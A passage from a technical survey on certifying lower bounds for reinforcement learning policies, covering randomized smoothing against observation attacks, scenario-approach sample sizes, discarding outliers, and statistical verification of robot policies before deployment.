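Kumar and colleagues tested three tasks with discrete actions (CartPole, Pong and Freeway) and one with a continuous action (mountain car). They present certified returns only as curves. In CartPole and one-round Pong, the guaranteed mean return of the noisy policy was higher than the return the original policy earned under attack. One-round Pong and their version of mountain car have a return of either 0 or 1, so the earlier table for perfect records also gives the highest certified returns possible in these two tasks. With 10,000 episodes and $B = 2\sigma$, a policy with an unperturbed return of 1 can have a certified return of at most 0.924.

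Their attack on the noisy policies did much less damage than the bounds allow. They leave open whether the bounds are loose or the attack is weak. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found that ordinary attacks on noisy policies can indeed be weak. They designed an attack that takes the added noise into account and compared it with a standard one, both with a perturbation radius of 0.05:

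| Game | No attack | Standard attack | Attack designed for noisy policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

On Freeway, the policy would have seemed almost immune to attack if tested only with the standard attack. These policies differ from those of Kumar and colleagues, so the results don't establish how loose the earlier bounds were.

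### The cost of the noise

The guarantee applies only to the policy with noise, which usually earns less reward than the original policy when nobody attacks it. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing with $\sigma = 0.10$ reduced the success rate without an attack to about 65% for every policy tested. The paper therefore recommends deploying the policies without smoothing and using the certificate only to check how smoothly they respond.

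The gap between a benchmark average and a certified return has three parts: the performance lost to the noise, the allowance for an attack, and the margin for sampling error. Running more episodes reduces only the sampling margin. Increasing $\sigma$ reduces the allowance for a given attack but usually increases the performance lost to the noise.

Newer methods use training to reduce this drawback. Sun and colleagues place a denoiser, a network trained to reconstruct the original observation, in front of a policy with discrete actions. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train a policy to widen the gap between its best and second-best actions. They also train it to imitate a second network, itself trained in the usual way, to keep the value estimates from growing too large. They report certified returns up to twice those of earlier training methods.

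*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* extends ReCePS to an objective that roughly equals the mean return minus a penalty on its variance. Training with a moderate penalty also raised the certified mean return. This fits the formula for normally distributed returns, in which the bound falls as their standard deviation rises. In Lunar Lander, the bounds rose with the penalty up to a point, then fell because the policy became too cautious.

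The advantage was greatest for large budgets, but those results should be treated with caution. The noise in Lunar Lander had a standard deviation of 0.05, and the budgets went up to 1, or $20\sigma$. Even at budgets well below that, any valid bound computed from a realistic number of episodes should be close to the lowest possible return, whatever the policy.

### Continuous control

The formula of Kumar and colleagues also works with continuous actions, as their mountain car experiment shows. CROP's tree search needs discrete actions because it has to list every action that an attack could cause.

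For continuous actions, Sun and colleagues developed S-PPO, which trains the policy on noisy observations. At each step, the controller computes an action for each of many noisy copies of the observation and uses the median of each action coordinate. A few extreme outputs hardly affect a median, so this works better than an average when the number of copies is small. Sun and colleagues also derived limits on how far an attack can move the action and a lower bound on the return. Under the strongest attack they tried, S-PPO earned 1.8 times as much reward as the best earlier smoothed policies.

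The 2025 and 2026 work on certified returns, from Wang and colleagues and *Certifying Lower Bounds*, is for discrete actions, so S-PPO still appears to be the main advance for continuous control. Policy smoothing could in principle give a bound for Hopper, for which the Munich group had no bound, because it needs only episodes from the simulator. The difficulty is finding a policy that still walks well when its observations contain enough noise to make the bound useful.

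## From sampled environments to environments never seen

A proof for one scenario covers only that scenario. Dividing a whole set of starting states into cells and proving a bound for each cell can take a trillion proofs when there are many state variables. A random sample needs far fewer proofs but supports a weaker claim. If a verifier proves a bound for each of several hundred randomly drawn scenarios, the lowest of those bounds probably holds for most scenarios outside the sample. The scenario approach, a branch of optimization theory, gives the confidence that this bound holds for at least a given fraction of scenarios.

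### How many scenarios are enough

Suppose we draw $N$ scenarios independently from one distribution, prove a lower bound on the return in each, and call the lowest bound $L$. The risk is the chance that a new scenario from the same distribution has a return below $L$.

To limit the risk to $e$, rank all possible scenarios by their verified bounds and mark the worst ones, up to a total probability of $e$. If even one of the $N$ draws lands among the marked scenarios, $L$ is no higher than that scenario's bound, so at most a share $e$ of new scenarios can fall below it. $L$ can be too high only if all $N$ draws miss the marked scenarios, which happens with probability $(1-e)^N$. The guarantee therefore holds with confidence $1-b$ once

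$$(1-e)^N \le b, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln b}{\ln(1-e)}.$$

At 99.9% confidence, a risk of 1% takes 688 scenarios and a risk of 0.1% takes 6,905. In the small system from the first section, where the start is uniform over [0.9, 1.1] and the true worst case is -1.925, the guarantee develops as follows:

| Scenarios | Lowest return in the sample, on average | Risk at 99.9% confidence |
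|---|---|---|
| 10 | -1.8932 | 50% |
| 100 | -1.9215 | 6.7% |
| 688 | -1.9245 | 1.0% |
| 6,905 | -1.9249 | 0.1% |

More scenarios can only lower $L$ or leave it unchanged, but they reduce the risk. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra scenarios than reducing the risk. At a risk of 1%, 459 scenarios give 99% confidence and 1,375 give 99.9999%, whereas a tenfold lower risk always takes about ten times as many scenarios.

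The formula doesn't include the number of state variables, so a drone with twelve needs the same 688 scenarios as a pendulum with two, although each proof may take longer. At 2 seconds each, roughly CORA's time for the set-trained navigation policy, 688 proofs would take 23 minutes. The resulting bound would hold under the worst observation errors for all but 1% of random starts. Yang and colleagues averaged their certified totals over 25 starts, which bounds an expected return. The lowest of the 25 totals would instead bound the return from a single random start, with at most an 11% risk of a lower return at 95% confidence, though only for their learned model.

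The guarantee doesn't limit how low the return can be in the remaining scenarios. If $L$ is 180, the risk is 1% and no return can be negative, the expected return is at least $0.99 \times 180 = 178.2$. If returns can be as low as $-10{,}000$, this lower bound falls to 78.2.

### Discarding the worst scenarios

One freak scenario can drag $L$ down a long way. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, worked out what it costs to ignore some of the sample. If we discard the $k$ lowest bounds and guarantee the next one up, the condition becomes

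$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, e^i (1-e)^{N-i} \le b.$$

The left side is the probability that at most $k$ of the $N$ draws are marked scenarios. With $k=0$ it reduces to $(1-e)^N$.

Suppose a verifier has produced 1,000 bounds, most of them near 190, with a handful of very low ones:

| Discarded | Guaranteed return | Risk at 99.9% confidence | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
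| 5 | 150 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 180 | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 185 | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 190 | 7.5% | 5.1% |

The first ten discards raise the bound by 160 points and the risk by 1.7 percentage points. The next forty raise the bound by only 10 more points and the risk by another 5.1 percentage points, so they are probably not worthwhile.

The last column is the risk averaged over many repetitions of the whole experiment, $(k+1)/(N+1)$. This formula follows from a law for conformal prediction, the calibration technique from the section on learned models. The law, given in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (2026), is that the risk follows a beta distribution when the threshold is one of the sampled values. Conformal prediction and scenario optimization share much of their mathematics, and *Bridging conformal prediction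 and scenario optimization* (2025) derives results of each from the other.

Campi and Garatti's example shows a similar trade-off with data points. They fitted a band around a curve to contain 2,000 random points. Dropping 10 points narrowed the band from 6.08 to 4.32 and raised the risk of missing a new point from 1.7% to 3.1%. Dropping 90 narrowed it to 2.06 and raised the risk to 9.7%.

They had to choose five quantities (four for the curve and one for the width), so the general formula gives a weaker bound. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) points out that this general bound isn't tight and proposes a way of removing constraints that has a better one. A return guarantee involves choosing only one number, $L$, so the simple formula above applies.

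Choosing $k$ after looking at the table lowers the confidence in the guarantee. Campi and Garatti add up the failure probabilities of all the rows considered, so five rows at 99.9% confidence each give 99.5% confidence for whichever row the user picks.

### When each environment's bound is itself only probable

So far every bound in the sample has been a proof. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) drop that requirement in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. In their leading example, a drone flies to a target through wind that changes from day to day. Each day is one environment, and the wind determines the drone's probabilities of drifting off course. Nobody knows those probabilities or how often each kind of day occurs.

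Performance here means the expected reward, or the probability of success, in one environment. The guarantee is that performance is high enough in most environments.

Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sample a set of environments and split it into a training group and a verification group.
2. Train the policy on the training group only.
3. In each verification environment, run many episodes and count how often each action leads to each next state. Turn each count into an interval for the true probability. For example, 9,000 successes in 10,000 tries give an interval of [0.888, 0.911] at 99.99% confidence.
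4. Compute the policy's performance with the worst probabilities in all the intervals. This is a lower bound for that environment, and it is valid with probability at least $1-\gamma$.
5. Take the lowest of these bounds as the guarantee.

The intervals form an interval Markov decision process, the kind of finite model that Bacci and Parker used. When more probabilities are unknown, each interval must hold with higher confidence, which makes it wider.

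Uncertainty now comes both from sampling the environments and from the bound in each one, which may be wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.0001$ and 300 verification environments. The chance that all 300 bounds are valid is $0.9999^{300} = 97.0\%$, below the 99% confidence they want, but the chance that at most one is invalid is 99.96%. They therefore allow a few invalid bounds and treat them as discarded scenarios. Suppose that at least $K$ of the $N$ bounds must be valid, and let $q$ be the probability that fewer are. If the whole guarantee may fail with probability $\eta$, that leaves $\eta - q$ for the sampling of environments. The discarding formula then gives the risk, with $k = N-K$ and $b = \eta - q$. With one invalid bound allowed, $q$ is 0.04%, $b$ is 0.96% and the risk is 2.2%. The published figure, 2.7%, is slightly more cautious.

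A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. Suppose a new environment's true performance is below $L$. If we ran the same test there, its computed bound would also be below $L$ with probability at least $1-\gamma$. So the share of environments that perform below $L$ is at most the share whose computed bound is below $L$, divided by $1-\gamma$. For 300 environments at 99% confidence, the basic formula limits the share with computed bounds below $L$ to 1.52%, and dividing by 0.9999 to account for the second layer barely changes it. Even bounds that are wrong 5% of the time would raise the risk only to 1.6%.

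### Guarantees and measured risk on six benchmarks

Schnitzer and colleagues ran up to a million episodes in each environment. They used 300 verification environments for five of the benchmarks and 150 for Firewire, a communication protocol. They then measured the true risk on 1,000 fresh environments:

| Benchmark | States | Worst true value in the sample | Guarantee | Risk bound | Measured risk |
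|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, chance of success | 4,096 | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft avoiding collision, chance of success | 303 | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle, chance of success | 411 | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Betting game, expected coins | 480 | 30.78 | 30.65 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Chain, expected steps (lower is better) | 7 | 127.2 | 128.0 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
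| Firewire, probability (lower is better) | 80,980 | 0.1946 | 0.1967 | 5.5% | 0.4% |

The guarantees lie within about 1% of the worst true values, so very little of the gap comes from loose analysis. The paper doesn't compare the guarantees with average performance across environments, so it doesn't show how large the real drop is.

The measured risks can be far below the risk bounds without the bounds being badly loose, because the bounds have to hold in 99 out of 100 repetitions, including those in which the sample happens to contain no bad environment. For 300 environments, the average risk is 1/301, or 0.33%, and the measurements scatter around it. The 99-out-of-100 requirement raises the figure from 0.33% to 1.5%, and the way the paper combines the two layers raises it further to 2.7%.

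Discarding the five worst environments raised the risk bound from 2.7% to 5.2%, and the measured risk rose to between 1.6% and 3.2% in the five benchmarks with 300 environments. With ten discarded, the bound was 7.5% and the measured risk was between 2.6% and 5.7%.

A tight guarantee doesn't imply a good policy. The paper uses two training methods, one that plans against the worst transition probabilities seen in training and one based on reinforcement learning across environments. On the vehicle task, the second method's policy had a guaranteed success rate of 0.0002, which was almost exactly its true worst case. On the chain task, the second method did much better than the first, with 127 expected steps against 485. The policy in that task has to make six successful moves in a row, using one action that succeeds with probability $p$ and another that succeeds with probability $1-p$, where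 $p$ is unknown. Choosing between them by tossing a fair coin each time succeeds half the time whatever $p$ is, and takes 126 steps on average. The second method seems to have learned a policy very close to this, which the first method couldn't do because it produces only deterministic policies.

None of these policies is a neural network, and all the benchmarks have finitely many states. The statistical part of the method also applies to neural network policies and to environments with infinitely many states.

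### Policies that perform many tasks

In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) remove the need for a finite model. They run the policy several times in each sampled task and compute a lower confidence bound on its mean return directly from those episodes. A task can be any environment, with its own physics, rewards or instructions, and the policy can be a neural network.

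The first layer is now a standard statistical problem. Suppose returns can range from 0 to 1,000 and have a standard deviation of 50 within a task. At 99.99% confidence, two common methods subtract the following amounts from the task's observed average:

| Episodes per task | Hoeffding's inequality | Empirical Bernstein inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 215 points | 256 points |
| 300 | 124 points | 90 points |
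| 1,000 | 68 points | 30 points |

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of returns, while the Bernstein version also uses their observed spread. In the paper, a third method, which uses the whole distribution of returns, was often the most competitive with few episodes.

For the second layer, the user picks a required performance level and counts the tasks whose lower bound misses it. The theorem then gives a lower limit on the probability that a new task meets the requirement. It resembles the 2024 result, but the best $K$ now depends on the data. To allow for this, the 1% failure probability has to cover all $n+1$ possible values of $K$ for $n$ tasks, which is expensive. These are the highest probabilities that the theorem can certify at 99% confidence, when every sampled task meets the requirement, next to the result of the shorter argument:

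| Tasks | The paper's theorem | Shorter argument |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.9% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 88.2% | 95.5% |
| 200 | 92.8% | 97.7% |

Schnitzer and colleagues tested neural network policies on a simulated cheetah and a two-legged walker whose mass and body size each varied from 0.37 to 2.7 times the normal value. A third policy steered a robot between coloured zones according to instructions such as "reach purple, and avoid green and yellow until then". They used 50 to 200 tasks with 100 to 1,000 episodes each, and estimated the true probabilities from ten million episodes per environment. The certified probabilities were always below the true ones but close to them, especially where the true probability was high. Each plotted curve is an average over ten repetitions, so it doesn't show the certificate from any single repetition. Computing a certificate took about a hundredth of a second.

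On a small grid world, the new bounds were tighter than those the 2024 method gave from the same data, and the gap was wider on a larger grid. The older method has to divide its confidence level among all the unknown transitions, whereas the new one estimates a single number per task.

These certificates for the cheetah cover full episodes of 1,000 steps, while CAROL's useful certificates covered fewer than 20. But the cheetah certificates don't account for an adversary, and they bound only the mean return in a task. The policy also receives the robot's mass and size as inputs, so the certificate depends on correct measurements of both after deployment.

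For a guarantee about one future episode, the paper recommends instead drawing a new task for every episode. Each task-episode pair is then an ordinary scenario with an observable return, and only one layer remains, so the basic formula applies directly. However, extra episodes in the same task don't help.

### Checking robot policies before deployment

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds this kind of check into training. Each scenario is a start state and a full sequence of disturbances, so one simulation determines the policy's return. The program first trains a policy on a small set of scenarios using evolution strategies, which make random changes to the network's weights and move toward the changes that scored well. The worst return in the set becomes the proposed lower bound. The program then draws new scenarios. If the policy breaks a safety rule or its return falls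 below the bound in any of them, the program adds that scenario to the training set and resumes training. Otherwise, the program certifies the policy.

On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot and one of the hardest standard benchmarks, this produced a lower bound of 12,240 on the return. The certificate guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that the share of scenarios with a fall or a return below the bound is at most the chosen risk. This is weaker than the claim by Curcio and colleagues that the robot never falls, whatever its initial state. In their tests, published policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning generally failed the safety checks.

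*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* applies the method to real hardware. Training begins with a small region of start states where a simple linear controller is provably stable under an approximate model. Each time a policy passes the check, at 1% risk and 99% confidence, the program enlarges the region and trains further. The enlargements reported earlier, 6.14-fold in volume for CartPole and 224-fold for a drone, both make the region about 1.57 times as wide along each axis. The volume increases differ because CartPole has four state variables and the drone has twelve.

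The results on the enlarged regions were as follows, with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for comparison:

| Task and policy | Estimated share of unsafe scenarios | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, verified policy | 0% | 447.84 |
| CartPole, SAC | 20.2% | 1.30 |
| Drone, verified policy | 0% | 459.86 |
| Drone, SAC | 18.7% | 124.73 |

Only the figures for the verified policies are guarantees. SAC and three safety-oriented variants converged to similar returns in training, so their learning curves barely indicated these failures. The tables omit average returns for the verified policies, so the gap between their average returns and the bounds is unknown.

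On a real cart and pole, the version trained with sensor and motor noise scored 987 to 996 points over 1,000 steps from three starting positions, while the linear controller scored 964 to 970. When a large fan blew at the real drone, the linear controller failed, but both verified policies completed the course.

Policies from the first stage of training had passed the same check on the initial, smaller region, with a certificate at 1% risk. But some failed when conditions differed from those in the sample. The cart-pole policy trained without noise couldn't stabilize the real cart and pole, and neither first-stage drone policy completed the course in a more detailed simulator.

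Training takes a lot of computation. The final drone policy took 14 hours on 1,000 processor cores, or 32 hours with noise, while SAC and its variants took about 10 hours on one core. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) has since used the same procedure for very small networks.

### What the sample has to satisfy

The guarantee assumes that the sampled environments are drawn independently. Suppose a team verifies 688 drone flights but makes them on only eight days, with 86 flights in the same wind each day. If performance depends mainly on the wind, the sample size is closer to eight than to 688. With eight scenarios, we can conclude at 99.9% confidence only that the risk is at most 58%.

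The formulas work for any distribution, even an unknown one, as long as the sample and the deployed system share it. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, make the same assumption about the paths a policy takes through its environment and call it "trivial". The assumption is mathematically simple, but it is probably the one most likely to fail in practice, as the first-stage policies illustrate.

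If the mismatch has a known limit, the guarantee can still hold with a higher risk, as in the work of Hashemi and colleagues. For example, if the sampling distribution and the real one differ by at most 3 percentage points in total variation, a risk of 1% becomes at most 4%. If no scenario is more than five times as likely in reality as in the sampling distribution, the risk becomes at most 5%. However, such a limit needs to be justified, which the 2026 multi-task work leaves to future research.

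The guarantee requires a policy fixed in advance, because a policy trained on the test scenarios may do well only on those. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore keep the test scenarios separate from the training ones. Choosing among finished policies causes a milder version of the same problem. If a team tests 100 policies on the same 688 scenarios and keeps the best, the probability of a false guarantee can rise from 0.1% to as much as 10%. Using 1,146 scenarios brings it back to 0.1%.

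Loops that test, retrain and test again need similar care, even when every test uses new scenarios. A policy with a risk just above 1% passes a test at 99% confidence about once in 100 attempts, so if the loop produces 20 such policies in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 18%. The robot study restarts verification with new scenarios after every failure, but the chance of wrongly passing a policy still accumulates if each attempt uses the same 1%. A simple remedy is to limit that chance to $1\%/(j(j+1))$ on attempt number $j$, because these limits add up to at most 1% however long the loop runs. The twentieth attempt would then need 1,060 scenarios instead of 459. Policies with a much higher risk are hardly a concern, since a policy with a 5% risk has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing 459 scenarios.

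### Why no finite sample covers every scenario

To claim that no scenario falls below $L$, we would need a risk of $e = 0$. The left side of $(1-e)^N \le b$ is then 1 for every $N$, so the condition never holds.

Any method that relies only on test results has this limitation. For any policy that has passed $N$ tests, there could be a second system that behaves identically except in a tiny set of scenarios, where it fails. If those scenarios are as rare as the failures of the CartPole policy (12 in 100 million starts), the sample will almost certainly miss them. The two systems then have identical test results, so no analysis of those results can distinguish them.

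A claim about every scenario therefore needs information beyond the sample. In the small system, we know that moving the start by 0.01 changes the return by at most 0.0175. If we test 20 evenly spaced starts from 0.905 to 1.095, every start in [0.9, 1.1] is within 0.005 of a tested one, so its return is at most 0.00875 lower. The lowest tested return is -1.91625, so no start has a return below -1.925, which is the true worst case. But the tests have to cover the whole set without gaps, which again takes far too many tests when many state variables can vary.
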